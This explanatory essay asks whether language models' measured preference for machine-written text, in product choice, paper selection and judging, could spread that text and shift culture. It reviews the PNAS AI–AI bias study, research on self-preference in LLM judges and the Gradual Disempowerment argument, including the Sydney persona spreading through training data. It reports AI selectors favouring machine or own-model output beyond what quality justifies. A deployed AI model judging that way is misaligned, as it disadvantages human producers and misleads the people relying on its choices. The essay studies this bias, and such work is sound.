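# How small AI biases in ranking, hiring and purchasing can add up to selection pressure on culture

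## What the argument claims and the ideas it uses

A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text and produces more of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People use them to write, and now also to rank search results, shortlist job applicants and pick products. In experiments, models that choose between two texts about the same thing often pick the one a model wrote. Some researchers argue that a bias like this, repeated over very many decisions, could change the kind of writing people produce and, in time, their culture.

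Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant for a desk lamp, and two shops sell the same lamp at the same price. One owner wrote her own description, and the other had a model write it. Over a hundred such requests, people who didn't know who wrote each description would split about evenly, but the assistant picks the machine-written listing 53 times. Shoppers and shops with few sales wouldn't notice the difference. A large seller that tests its listings against one another eventually would, and it would rewrite the weaker ones to resemble the stronger ones. Smaller sellers then copy the large one, so the assistant's next choices come from a market with more machine-written listings.

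The *selector* is whoever or whatever makes the choice, whether the assistant or a shopper. *Machine-written text* is text that a model produced or fully rewrote, whoever submits it. The *per-decision bias* is how much more often a selector picks the machine-written option than a fair comparison would justify. Machine-written descriptions might be better, so researchers need a standard for what counts as fair. They usually use the *human baseline*, which is how often people pick the machine-written option when they don't know its origin. In the lamp case, the baseline is 50 in a hundred and the bias is three in a hundred.

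The case is invented, but it has close counterparts. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly this choice with models now several generations old, and found that the models chose the machine-written description more often than people did. Over half of US consumers used AI to decide on purchases over the 2026 Thanksgiving weekend, according to Yicai Global's *AI Is Reshaping US Online Shopping* (2026), and Chinese online sellers are adapting their marketing and products so that AI systems understand and recommend them. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reported that AI traffic to US retail sites was 91% higher than the year before. These figures show that shoppers consult assistants, but they don't measure how often the assistant makes the choice instead of the shopper, which is probably much less common.

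The argument from the lamp to culture at large has five premises, and each is open to test.

1. **Model selectors lean towards machine-written text.** To test this, researchers show a model pairs of texts about the same thing, and show people the same pairs blind.
2. **Models settle many decisions.** What counts is the *delegated share*, the fraction of decisions in a market that a model in effect settles. A shopper who reads the assistant's suggestion and then browses for an hour has delegated little. Usage records can give an estimate.
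3. **The leans agree.** If one company's model favoured polished copy and another's favoured plain copy, their choices would partly cancel. Running many models on the same pairs shows whether they do.
4. **Winners multiply.** Other producers copy the texts that win, or the winners earn the money, rank or reputation to produce more. Following producers over time would show whether losing sales makes them change how they write.
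5. **Nothing cancels the effect.** Buyers might come to distrust glossy listings, or a marketplace might correct its rankings. The test is to look for such reactions, and for the predicted shift in real markets.

The argument depends on all five. A model's bias, however strong, has no effect if nobody lets the model choose. Even a weak bias might have a considerable effect if the model decides half of all purchases.

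To judge whether a measured bias matters, a researcher first needs to know how large it is in a single decision, after controlling for quality, and how fast a bias of that size would change market shares if nothing else changed. The effect also depends on how many decisions models actually determine and whether their biases favor the same things. In hiring, small disadvantages can accumulate over a career because an applicant goes through several selections. The researcher then needs to consider what might enlarge the shift (past success, imitation, and machine text returning as training data) and what reactions might reverse it. The last step is to check the result against observed market shares.

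The premise that nothing cancels the effect looks like the weakest, and economists have argued over an older version of it. Laurito and colleagues recount that Gary Becker showed the effect of biased employers disappears over time under perfect competition, while in later models with market friction or imperfectly rational employers, the bias can persist. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round of selection, in which people choose among AI models, so shoppers could drop an assistant whose picks they disliked. In the lamp case, though, they have no reason to, because they get the same lamp at the same price either way. Competition can put a biased assistant at a disadvantage only where the bias leads to worse purchases.

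### Variants, selection and drift

Researchers who study cultural evolution treat culture as a population of *cultural variants*, which are forms that people can copy from one another, such as a recipe, a turn of phrase, a page layout or a way of describing lamps. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) name three properties that make such a population evolve. Variation means that different variants exist side by side, transmission means that they pass from one person to another, and selection means that some become more common because people adopt them more often. In the lamp market, the two styles of description are the variants, sellers transmit them by imitating one another, and the assistant does part of the selecting. Search engines and social media feeds were already doing some of this selecting long before language models, by ranking what people see.

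*Selection pressure* is a consistent difference in how often selectors choose variants and producers then copy them. The variants' shares also change by chance, which is called *drift*. For example, a listing may sell out and be imitated because it happened to be at the top of the page on a busy day, even though nobody preferred its wording. Drift has no preferred direction, and it moves the shares less in each round when a market contains more decisions, whereas a bias pushes the same way every time. If the assistant chooses one style 53 times in a hundred, it takes more than a thousand choices to distinguish the bias from luck. Chance will therefore mostly decide which style spreads in a market with a few dozen sales a month, but the bias can decide it in a market with millions, provided the other premises hold.

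This result can occur without anyone intending it. The assistant's developers may never have thought about who writes product descriptions, the assistant needs no goal beyond answering the request, and the sellers just want to sell lamps. If shops with hand-written listings earn a little less and close a little more often, the mix of listings changes even if no seller copies another. This pattern is familiar in linguistics. *Technohybridism* (2026) draws on Rudi Keller's account of language change as an invisible-hand process, in which people mean only to communicate but together change the language without planning to. On this view, generative AI is a new contributor to that process.

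There is some evidence that a weak bias can have a strong effect among people. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, review experiments in which large groups invented shared categories for things they had never seen before. Weak biases in individual judgment were enough to predict which categories a whole group would settle on, even though its members thought quite differently. The result applies only partly to markets. Those groups were building a common language, where everyone gains by agreeing, but a lamp seller gains little from sounding like other sellers unless buyers or their assistants reward it.

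*An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) holds that culture does not evolve by Darwinian selection at all, because people deliberately rework ideas as they think them through, and this outweighs the random changes that Darwinian selection acts on. On this account, a selectionist has to treat people as passive copiers. In *The dynamics of cultural systems*, Jansson (2026) raises the related difficulty that cultural variants get their meaning from one another. Ripped jeans, for example, once suggested poverty, then punk rebellion, then fashion, and nothing about the rips themselves explains these meanings.

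The lamp argument can still hold if both points are right, since it requires only countable forms whose shares change when selectors favour one of them and producers respond. Sellers don't have to copy word for word. A seller who has a model rewrite her listing may change every sentence and still pass on the property that matters here, that a model wrote it. Jansson's point weakens the argument more. "Machine-written" may be a bundle of traits (length, fluency, tidy formatting, a certain vocabulary), and a selector may respond to only one of them. If that trait is length, people can write longer descriptions by hand, and machine-written text loses its advantage even though there is still selection pressure for length.

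### The claim in *Gradual Disempowerment*

The broader claim about culture comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025), a paper on how people might lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without any AI system seizing power. Jan Kulveit is also an author of the product-description experiments.

The paper argues in section 3.4.2 that AI systems exert a selection pressure on culture once they can create, spread and select cultural works. It says this pressure might favour variants that AIs understand easily, that they pass on easily, or that benefit AI systems in general. It also says that works which use AI for creation, refinement and distribution will likely outcompete purely human ones in many domains. It doesn't estimate the rate or size of either effect. An AI bias towards machine-written text would be one example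 of this pressure.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted the conversations and journalists wrote about them, which put the persona into the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say that the harm was small and treat the episode as an early sign of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily. The episode is decent evidence for that kind of spread but weak evidence for biased selection, because no model chose Sydney over an alternative, and people made it famous because it fascinated them.

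Culture has always changed, but until now every variant has needed human hosts to remember it, use it and pass it on. Variants that helped their hosts, such as good recipes or ways of settling quarrels, often spread because the communities that held them did well. Harmful variants spread too, but a practice that badly damaged its community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. The paper calls this a guardrail, though a far from perfect one. People also steer culture on purpose, through schools, criticism and moderation. The paper's concern is that if AI systems take over creating, passing on and choosing variants, a variant's effect on people can matter less to whether it spreads.

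Kulveit's later essay *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* illustrates the point with Black Forest cake. The cake has many versions, and which of them spread depends on taste, ingredients and, lately, how they look in photographs. No recipe is a million words long, and none kills the person who bakes it. Human memory and survival limit which versions can spread, and ideas that travel among machines might escape those limits. One reader replied that there is no reason to expect such ideas to become harmful to people, only to stop being shaped by what people need. That seems right as far as it goes, since removing the limits makes harmful variants possible but doesn't by itself make them common. Another reader complained that writing on the subject is too abstract and asked for concrete mechanisms.

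The lamp market is a concrete example of how selection can become slightly less dependent on people. Only the lamp's description has begun to depend on an AI reader, since a person still has to like the lamp and can return it.

### Three outcomes that can come apart

Discussions of this subject often fail to distinguish three outcomes: machine-like style spreads, people who write without AI lose income or reach, and people lose influence over what culture becomes.

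Suppose ten lamp sellers each have a tenth of the sales and write their own listings. One starts using a model to write its listing and gains a few sales. The others do the same within the year, and each seller has a tenth of the sales again. All ten listings are now machine-written, but buyers still decide which lamps are worth having. The lasting cost is the price of the model, which Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". Wide exposure to machine style also doesn't oblige anyone to adopt it. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) argues that exposure limits which language forms people encounter and how often, but that speakers still select among them, and may select differently once a form strikes them as "AI-like".

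Bias lowers sellers' incomes only if some sellers cannot or will not switch to AI. Laurito and colleagues expect the burden to fall on people without the money or know-how to use the best models, and warn that lost sales now can mean less capital later. But incomes can also fall when no selector is biased. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes AI-made work displacing human work because it costs less and is tailored more closely to each reader. A drop in writers' earnings alone is therefore poor evidence that selectors are biased.

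A way of using AI can benefit individuals while reducing cultural variety. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) uses a simulation to compare people who let AI produce most of their output with people who take its suggestions but remain the main producers. The first type wins when individuals compete, even though it reduces cultural variety more. The second type can win when groups compete and the boundaries between groups are strong.

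Influence over culture depends on who does the choosing. Sahoo distinguishes the displacement of human producers from the displacement of human selection, where AI systems decide which works reach people, and the displacement of human participation, where people form their views with AI systems as partners. Kulveit and colleagues allow that human-oriented culture could flourish more than ever and still become marginal. They compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new tools and wider audiences but little influence in the states around them. In their extreme case, people no longer understand or benefit from what the culture produces.

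None of that depends on style. Suppose a model selects a bookshop's stock and strongly favors human prose. Every book has a human author, and some of those authors do very well. Yet no person chose the books, and counting the machine-written titles would not reveal the problem.

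## Measuring the preference in a single decision

A model's *machine-preference rate*, p, is the share of machine-against-human pairs in which it picks the machine-written option. A model with no preference has a p of 0.5. The fullest measurements of p come from Laurito and colleagues, who published three tests, including the product test, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in July 2025.

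### The paired-choice test

They began with human-written texts: descriptions of 109 products from an e-commerce site, abstracts of 100 scientific papers, and plot summaries of 250 films from Wikipedia. Five models then each wrote a competing text for every item. Two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Anyone can download the other three, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B.

The writing model needed the facts about an item without the wording of the human text. For products, GPT-4 reduced the human description to a list of features, and the writing model worked from that list and the product's title. For papers, it received everything except the abstract, along with a word limit, because without one it wrote abstracts two to three times as long as the human ones. For films, it received only the title and year, so it had to rely on what it had learned about the film in training. A machine-written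 film summary could therefore differ from the human one in content as well as style, which makes the film results harder to interpret.

Each of the five models then served as a selector and judged texts written by all five, including its own. The selector had to choose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy, rather than which text it preferred. In the 2024 preprint of the study, Laurito and colleagues report that they told the model a client wanted a decision, and that it had to pick one product even if the products were more or less identical. The products were in fact identical, so nothing about the product itself could justify a preference.

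The researchers showed each pair to the selector twice, once in each order. They then used a second query to extract the number of the chosen option from the selector's free-text answer. If the selector hadn't made a clear choice, they excluded the answer as invalid. For each combination of writer and selector, p is the number of machine-written picks divided by the number of valid answers.

People judged only the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a comparison with people is possible only for those two writers.

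| Writer | Kind of text | Models picking the machine text | People picking the machine text | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| GPT-4 | Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| GPT-4 | Film summaries | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 | Paper abstracts | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | Film summaries | 56% | 57% | −1 |

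Models chose GPT-4's product descriptions almost nine times in ten, while people chose them about one time in three. The difference between models and people is much smaller for papers and films, and it disappears for film summaries written by GPT-3.5.

In one outside check of these figures, Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recalculated the results for all 75 combinations of writer, selector and kind of text from the counts in the study's public code repository. Every result matched the published value. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Averaged over all five writers and all five selectors, p is about 0.78 for products, 0.61 for papers and 0.63 for films.

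Exaggerated product descriptions may explain a modest part of the preference for AI-written text in some models, but they can't explain most of it. One of the prompts in the preprint asked for descriptions that would attract buyers, and the results tended to overstate the product compared with the human listings. Laurito and colleagues therefore also tried a prompt without that request. GPT-4 still chose its own descriptions 87% of the time, compared with 88% before, while the rate for Llama 3 70B fell from 89% to 79%.

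The preprint also included much smaller selectors. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) chose GPT-4's product descriptions only 53% of the time, while the Qwen models with 14 and 72 billion chose them 84% and 83% of the time. Perhaps the smallest model could hardly tell the two texts apart, in which case a low p doesn't always mean that a selector is fair.

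### The human baseline

A high p may only reflect better writing, so Laurito and colleagues subtract the human baseline, h. The bias per decision is p minus h. For GPT-4's abstracts, that is 78% minus 61%, or 17 percentage points.

The subtraction relies on the assumption that real signs of quality in the prose should sway human readers too, so the human rate is a rough upper limit on the share of the preference that quality can explain. This is reasonable for lamps but less secure for papers, because an abstract is a sample of the authors' writing, which a selector may be right to consider. The preprint also concedes that models could be "superhuman" shoppers who notice useful signs that people miss, though it calls this unlikely.

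When a model makes the choice, the rate at which machine-written text spreads depends on p, whatever the reason for the preference. The difference between p and h shows how much of that spread comes from having a model choose instead of a person. If both were 0.7, for example, machine-written text would spread just as fast if people made all the choices.

The baseline is the weakest part of the study. It comes from 13 research assistants hired through an online job board, with six working on each dataset, and the researchers call it preliminary. The preprint lists 322 judgments for GPT-3.5's product descriptions. If those were independent, h would be accurate to about five points either way, but they come from a handful of people with different tastes. If individual rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over six people has a standard error of about 6 points, and the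 plausible range extends at least 12 points in each direction. The 53-point difference for GPT-4's product descriptions is much larger than an error of that size, but such an error could account for the 12-point difference for its film summaries.

In the preprint, the researchers also counted human and model answers differently. They kept people's "no preference" answers in the total but dropped the models' invalid answers. Of the 322 human judgments on GPT-3.5's product descriptions, 94 favoured the machine text, 185 the human text, and 42 neither. The reported rate of 29% is 94 divided by 322, but without the neutral answers it is 34%. Excluding them changes the result more for GPT-3.5's abstracts, where 114 judgments favoured the machine text, 100 the human text, and 35 neither. The reported rate of 46% looks like a slight preference for human writing, but without the neutral answers it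 is 53%. If the published rates include neutral answers in the same way, the biases in the table are too large by roughly two to eight percentage points.

People may be biased too. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared how people and models rated answers to health questions from different sources, including AI. It reports the results as odds ratios, where the odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For human raters, the odds of a higher rating were 2.65 times as great when the answer came from another human. The corresponding ratio for answers from the rater's own model family was 1.66 for Gemini and 1.23 for GPT-5. The human answers may have been better, or the human raters may have disliked machine prose for reasons unrelated to quality. In the second case, people aren't a neutral standard, and subtracting h makes the models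 look more biased than they are.

### Position bias and missing answers

Many models tend to pick an option because of where it appears in the list, which is called *position bias*. Laurito and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 picked the first of two product descriptions 73% of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with film summaries. Some models have the opposite bias. Qwen2.5, for example, picked the first abstract only 40% of the time.

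Showing each pair in both orders prevents this habit from favouring either kind of text, but the habit can still make a preference look weaker than it is. In the researchers' example, a model takes the first option 80% of the time regardless of content. In the other 20% of cases it chooses by content, and picks the machine-written text nine times in ten. Since the machine-written text comes first in half of the trials, the habit contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 to the observed p, and the content contributes 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The observed p is therefore 0.58, though the underlying preference is 0.90.

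The right number depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to understand the model needs 0.90, but 0.58 is correct for predicting sales in a market where listings appear in random order. There, the model makes the other 80% of its choices by position, which weakens the effect of its preference for machine text. Real listings rarely appear in random order, however, and position bias then passes on any bias in the ranking. If an earlier ranking step put the machine-written listing on top 60% of the time, the same model would choose it in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 66% of cases.

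The order of the options considerably affects individual results. Żatuchin could trace positions in 27 of the runs. In those runs, the rate of picking the first option ranged from 11% to 92%, and order decided 40% of the items in the median run. Leaving out the items that order decided changed p by about 15 points on average and by 42 at most. A single combination of writer and selector is therefore poor evidence, and averages over many combinations are more reliable.

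Newer models still show position bias. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how AI agents, meaning models that act by calling tools such as a weather service, choose between two tools from their listings. When the listings were identical, two small models of the GPT-5.4 generation chose the first-listed tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second, or roughly 86% against 14%. In a more exploratory test, Claude favoured the second-listed tool. If a bias as strong as GPT-5.4's persisted when the listings differed, content would decide only about 28% of the choices, and even a preference of 0.90 would produce an observed p of only 0.61. The bias is probably weaker when the listings differ, so this estimate is closer to a worst case.

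Invalid answers can also distort p. The repository holds three runs in which GPT-3.5 chose between human film summaries and GPT-4's. According to Żatuchin, it failed to make a clear choice in 22 of 500 trials in one run, 94 in another and 142 in the third, and p rose with the failures, from 0.54 to 0.66 to 0.70. The published figure is 0.70, but it would have been 0.64 if the 142 missing answers had split evenly. Most combinations are far more stable. Where the repository holds several runs of the same combination, the median spread between them is about one point.

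### The exchange in PNAS

In September 2025, PNAS published a letter about the study, together with a reply. In the letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) doubted that the experiments show discrimination against humans as such. Nobody told the selectors who wrote which text, so they may have responded to surface features of style without recognising authorship. Yu also suspected that some of the human texts were less polished, especially if amateurs had written them, and asked for a test against expert writing. Finally, Yu argued that if training teaches models what effective communication looks like, their preference may reflect efficiency rather than prejudice.

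Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that most of the human texts were already written by experts. E-commerce sellers often hire professionals, and scientists work hard on their abstracts. Volunteers write Wikipedia's plot summaries, but many other sites reuse them. The researchers were willing to call the effect a response to style, but held that a selector still makes a mistake when it treats a certain style as evidence of a better product, and that people who write differently are still disadvantaged. As for efficiency, they had set out to study the risk of text that communicates well with AI agents and less well with people.

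The two sides hardly disagree about style, and settling that question wouldn't change how fast machine-written text gains ground. The answer does matter to the people who lose out, because anyone can learn to imitate a style. The main dispute is about quality, and the reply settles less of it. Its point that sellers *often* hire professionals is weak evidence about these 109 listings. The stronger answer is that people preferred the human product descriptions by a wide margin, which would be strange if the human texts were worse. That answer doesn't work for papers and films, because people, like the models, mostly favored the machine-written versions. The case for bias there rests on models favoring them somewhat more than a few research assistants did. Both sides called for larger and more varied groups of human judges.

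### Lessons from research on own-model preference

The most careful methods for separating bias from quality come from research on models as judges, which developers often use to grade the output of other models. Researchers have long suspected that these judges favour their own output. This *own-model preference* is a model's preference for its own text beyond any preference for machine-written text in general. Four studies show that a raw rate can easily exaggerate it. They test whether a model favours its own work over that of other models, so they bear only indirectly on a general preference for machine text, but their methods are still useful for checking p.

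Some self-preference is deserved. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks with checkable answers, and looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When the largest Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models favoured their own solution to a mathematics problem, it was correct more than 95% of the time. For facts and code, the figure was between 81% and 89%. But when the largest Qwen model's own solution to a mathematics problem was wrong, the model still preferred it to a correct rival 86% of the time.

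Product descriptions have no answer key, so nobody can compute the deserved share for them. That share could well be lower than in mathematics, because both descriptions list the same features of the same lamp and differ mainly in wording. A better human baseline would be useful, since it is the only check on quality.

A rate can also look like bias when the judge is only guessing. If a model gets a hard question wrong and can't tell its own answer from a better one, it will pick its own about half the time, and a researcher who counts each such pick as self-preference will find a lot of it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took the cases in which the judge's answer was inferior, replaced that answer with an equally inferior one from another model, and recorded how often the judge voted for the substitute. Only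 the excess over that rate counts as self-preference. With Llama 3.1 8B judging translations, this correction reduced the measured self-preference from 42% to 3%. Across 37,448 comparisons that repeated four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the original effect remained. But Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, kept more than half of its self-preference on general instructions.

Guessing pushes p towards 0.5, the neutral value, so it can't create a p of 0.78, and this result doesn't justify cutting p by nine-tenths. But guessing can inflate the *difference* between p and h when people dislike the machine text. People chose GPT-3.5's product descriptions 29% of the time. A selector that tossed a coin would choose them 50% of the time, and so would appear to have a bias of 21 points. The measured difference was 37 points, of which only 16 were above 0.5. For GPT-4's descriptions, 39 of the 53 points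 were above 0.5. Reports of a per-decision bias should include p, because a large difference can come mostly from people's dislike of the machine text.

Judges also differ in how generous they are, and models in how good their work is. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, controlled for both with ten current models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Instead of writing prose, each model repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences. All ten models then scored the sets from 1 to 7 without knowing their source. In the raw scores, GPT-5.5 rated its own sets 0.86 points above those of other models, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points below. Much of this reflected quality. Kimi K2.6, for example, had the largest gap in its own favour, but nearly every other judge also rated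 its sets highly.

The researchers then estimated the effect of judging one's own work, adjusting for each judge's severity and the general quality of each model's sets. The effect was 0.18 points across all ten judges, but only 0.003 points, effectively zero, after excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same one or two scores. Telling a judge that a set was its own did raise the score. The test shows that current models don't automatically favour choices like their own, but it can't show whether they favour machine-written text, because it included no model prose and no human alternative.

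Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for quality by comparing only similarly good answers. Two strong models scored 20 other models' answers to 100 questions, and the researchers paired answers whose scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Each judge saw the pairs in both orders, and a choice counted only if the judge made it both times. The researchers measured how often each judge chose its own answer, then subtracted how often it chose some other model's answer in similar pairs. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of the matched pairs and another model's in 43%, a self-preference of 0.31. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rates were 19% and 42%, a self-preference of −0.23, meaning it was biased against its own answers. Eight of the 20 judges favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and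 three were close to zero.

This matching method would work on human and machine texts only if people, rather than models, matched the pairs. If models favor machine-written prose, they will also give it higher scores, so in a pair with equal scores, the human text will be better than the machine text.

The PNAS figures probably contain little own-model preference to remove, because Żatuchin could not detect any in them. Those selectors preferred machine-written text regardless of which model wrote it.

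### A test that found no preference

In at least one setting, a careful test found no preference for machine-written text. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), all at Google DeepMind, studied models that grade how relevant a passage is to a search query. They took 4,000 query-passage pairs from two standard test collections. People had already graded the passages, most of which date from before AI writing tools became common. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote each passage, and a related model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, graded both versions on a four-level scale.

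Gemini 1.5 Pro gave slightly more low grades to the rewritten passages, if anything, whereas a judge that liked machine prose should have graded them higher. The researchers also ranked the passages by their human grades and used Gemini's grades to score the quality of that ranking from 0 to 1. On one collection, the score was 0.868 with the rewritten text and 0.883 with the original. On the other, it was 0.825 with the rewritten text and 0.818 with the original. Neither difference was statistically significant.

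The difference in task seems the most likely reason this test came out so differently from the product test. Whether a passage answers a query depends little on its style, but when a model must recommend one of two identical products, only the descriptions differ. The rewritten passages also stayed close to human originals, while the product descriptions were composed from a list of features. The four-level scale may also have been too coarse to register a slight preference that would still decide a choice between two equals. This can't be the whole explanation, because Balog and colleagues also tried RankT5, a ranking model that gives finer scores, and rewriting hardly changed those either. The few changes went up about as often as down. If the task is the reason, a search engine that ranks strictly by relevance would put little pressure on style, even if it ran on the same model as a biased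 shopping assistant.

The same experiments did find another kind of agreement among models. When human graders judged the passages in one collection, the ranking based on their grades scored 0.892, the highest possible, and a ranking by Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.747. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, the ranking by Flash, a related model, scored 0.947, higher than the 0.864 for the ranking based on human grades. Models can therefore agree on which passages are good regardless of who wrote them.

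### How well the figures apply to current models

The models that made the choices in the PNAS study all date from 2024 or earlier, and people now use models several generations newer. The 2026 tests of newer models measured related biases. GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries showed no preference for their own choices of story elements, GPT-5 leaned only mildly towards its own family's answers in the health study, and the small GPT-5.4 models had a severe position bias. Updating p and h would require a test in which both people and current models choose between a human-written and a machine-written description of the same item, and none of these tests did this.

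It isn't clear which way the figures will have moved. Newer models write better, which should raise p, but it should also raise h because people will like the texts more. If h rises faster than p, the per-decision bias shrinks even as machine-written text wins more often. Newer selectors also usually reason at length before they answer. Chen and colleagues found that this reduced undeserved self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found the benefit inconsistent once they controlled for guessing, and some Qwen models got worse. A more capable selector might notice that both texts describe the same lamp and choose on price. Or it might be better at telling the two kinds of prose apart, as the larger Qwen models in the preprint were, and so have a stronger preference.

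### Low, middle and high values for p

The evidence is uneven, so a range is more useful than a single estimate. The values below are for a choice between two options of similar quality, shown in random order, one with a human-written text and one with a machine-written text.

The low value is 0.53, the rate in the lamp example. It fits a selector with a moderate preference and a strong position bias. If position decides 72% of the choices, as with the small GPT-5.4 models, a preference of 0.60 in the rest gives an overall rate of 0.53. Real options also differ in price, ratings and delivery time, and the more choices these differences decide, the closer p gets to 0.5. For relevance judging, the best estimate is 0.5.

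The middle value is 0.60, and two calculations give about that figure. The raw averages are 0.61 for papers and 0.63 for films. In the four comparisons with people for those two kinds of text, the models' preference was 17, 12, 11 and −1 points above the human baseline, or about 10 on average. Adding that to the neutral 0.5 gives 0.60. This is probably the best single guess for choices in which the wording matters and the options are otherwise similar, though it depends on old models and very few human judges.

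The high value is 0.78, the average for product descriptions across all writers and selectors. GPT-4's descriptions scored higher, at 0.89, but GPT-4 was the most successful writer, and the two listings in the test differed only in their text. A real market contains texts by many models and gives selectors more information, so the average is a more sensible upper value. It needs no reduction for quality, because people preferred the human-written descriptions. That preference is not a reason to raise the value either, since p already measures what the models chose.

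## Converting a preference into a change in market share

The values 0.53, 0.60 and 0.78 each describe a preference in a single choice. How fast that preference changes a market depends on which texts compete in each choice and on what producers do afterwards. Two simple models differ only in how the texts compete, and machine-written text spreads about twice as fast in one as in the other.

Both models describe a market with a fixed number of places, such as the listings on a shopping site. In each *round*, selectors choose among the current texts, and producers then refill every place with copies of the winners. A copy only has to be the same kind of text as the winner, so each machine-written winner leads to another machine-written text. In the formulas, x is the machine-written share of the market and x′ is that share one round later.

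### Paired contests

Suppose each place goes to the winner of a contest between two texts picked at random from the market. Both texts are machine-written with probability x², and then a machine-written text is bound to win. The pair is mixed with probability 2x(1 − x), and the machine-written text wins a share p of those contests. Together that makes x² + 2px(1 − x), which simplifies to:

x′ = x + x(1 − x)(2p − 1)

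If x is 10% and p is 0.60, for example, 1% of the pairs contain two machine-written texts and 18% are mixed. The new share is 1% plus 0.60 × 18%, or 11.8%.

The factor 2p − 1 is the *selection coefficient*, s, which measures one variant's advantage over another in each round. It is 0.2 when p is 0.60 and zero when the selector is neutral. The factor x(1 − x) makes the change slow while either variant is rare, because few pairs then contain both. The share follows an S-shaped curve over time and changes fastest at 50%.

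The same equation appears in two other fields. *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, by Goldberg and Deb, derives it for programs that solve problems by breeding candidate solutions, where the better of two random candidates wins with a fixed probability. *Model 3*, a chapter of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, reaches it through copying rather than contests. Each person looks at one other person at random and, if that person has the favoured form, adopts it with probability s. The model therefore also fits lamp sellers who look at one rival each month and sometimes imitate a machine-written listing, but never switch back.

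### Choice from a large pool

The pool model represents an assistant that searches a whole catalogue rather than comparing listings two at a time. For every place, the assistant considers every text in the market, and each machine-written text is p/(1 − p) times as likely to win as each human-written one. If p is 0.60, that ratio is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5.

This model is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the machine-written share divided by the human-written share. Each round multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p). A machine-written share of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. One round with a p of 0.60 multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises them to 0.167 and the share to 14.3%, compared with 11.8% in paired contests.

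*Reliable detection and quantification of selective forces in language change* (Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues, 2023) uses this rule to study how one word form replaces another. Its model multiplies the odds by e^s in each generation, so the selection coefficient s corresponds to ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 0.41 when p is 0.60. Goldberg and Deb simulated a ratio of exactly 1.5, starting with one copy of the better type among 200, and the results closely followed the formula.

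The table gives the number of rounds until machine-written text, starting from 10%, reaches half of the market.

| Machine-preference rate (p) | Rounds in paired contests | Rounds in choice from a pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 111 | 55 |
| 0.53 | 38 | 19 |
| 0.55 | 23 | 11 |
| 0.60 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.78 | 5 | 2 |

Going from 50% to 90% takes about the same time, and so does going from 1% to 10%. A new form can therefore spread for a long time before anyone notices it.

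### Why the rule of choice matters

The twofold difference arises because, when machine-written texts are rare, human-written texts in the paired contests mostly face each other. Each text enters two contests per round on average, and every contest has one winner, so a typical human-written text leaves about one copy. A machine-written text nearly always faces a human-written rival, so with a p of 0.60 it leaves an average of 2 × 0.60 = 1.2 copies, an advantage of 20%. In the pool, every text competes with every other text for each place, so the full ratio of 60 to 40 applies, which is an advantage of 50%.

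Most real choices lie between these extremes. If a selector compares several random options and the ratio of 1.5 holds within the set, a rare machine-written text leaves 1.36 copies when there are five options and 1.43 when there are ten. Longer shortlists speed up the change, especially when the preference is strong. With a p of 0.78, the number of copies rises from 1.56 in pairs to 3.55 in a large pool.

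That extrapolation is uncertain, because Laurito and colleagues tested only pairs. A selector choosing among thirty lamps might sort by price and hardly read the descriptions, or it might narrow the list quickly by favouring polished prose. In the extreme case, it would pick a machine-written text whenever the set contained one. Goldberg and Deb show that while the favoured type is rare, its share is then multiplied each round by the size of the set, so with sixteen options it would grow sixteenfold in a round.

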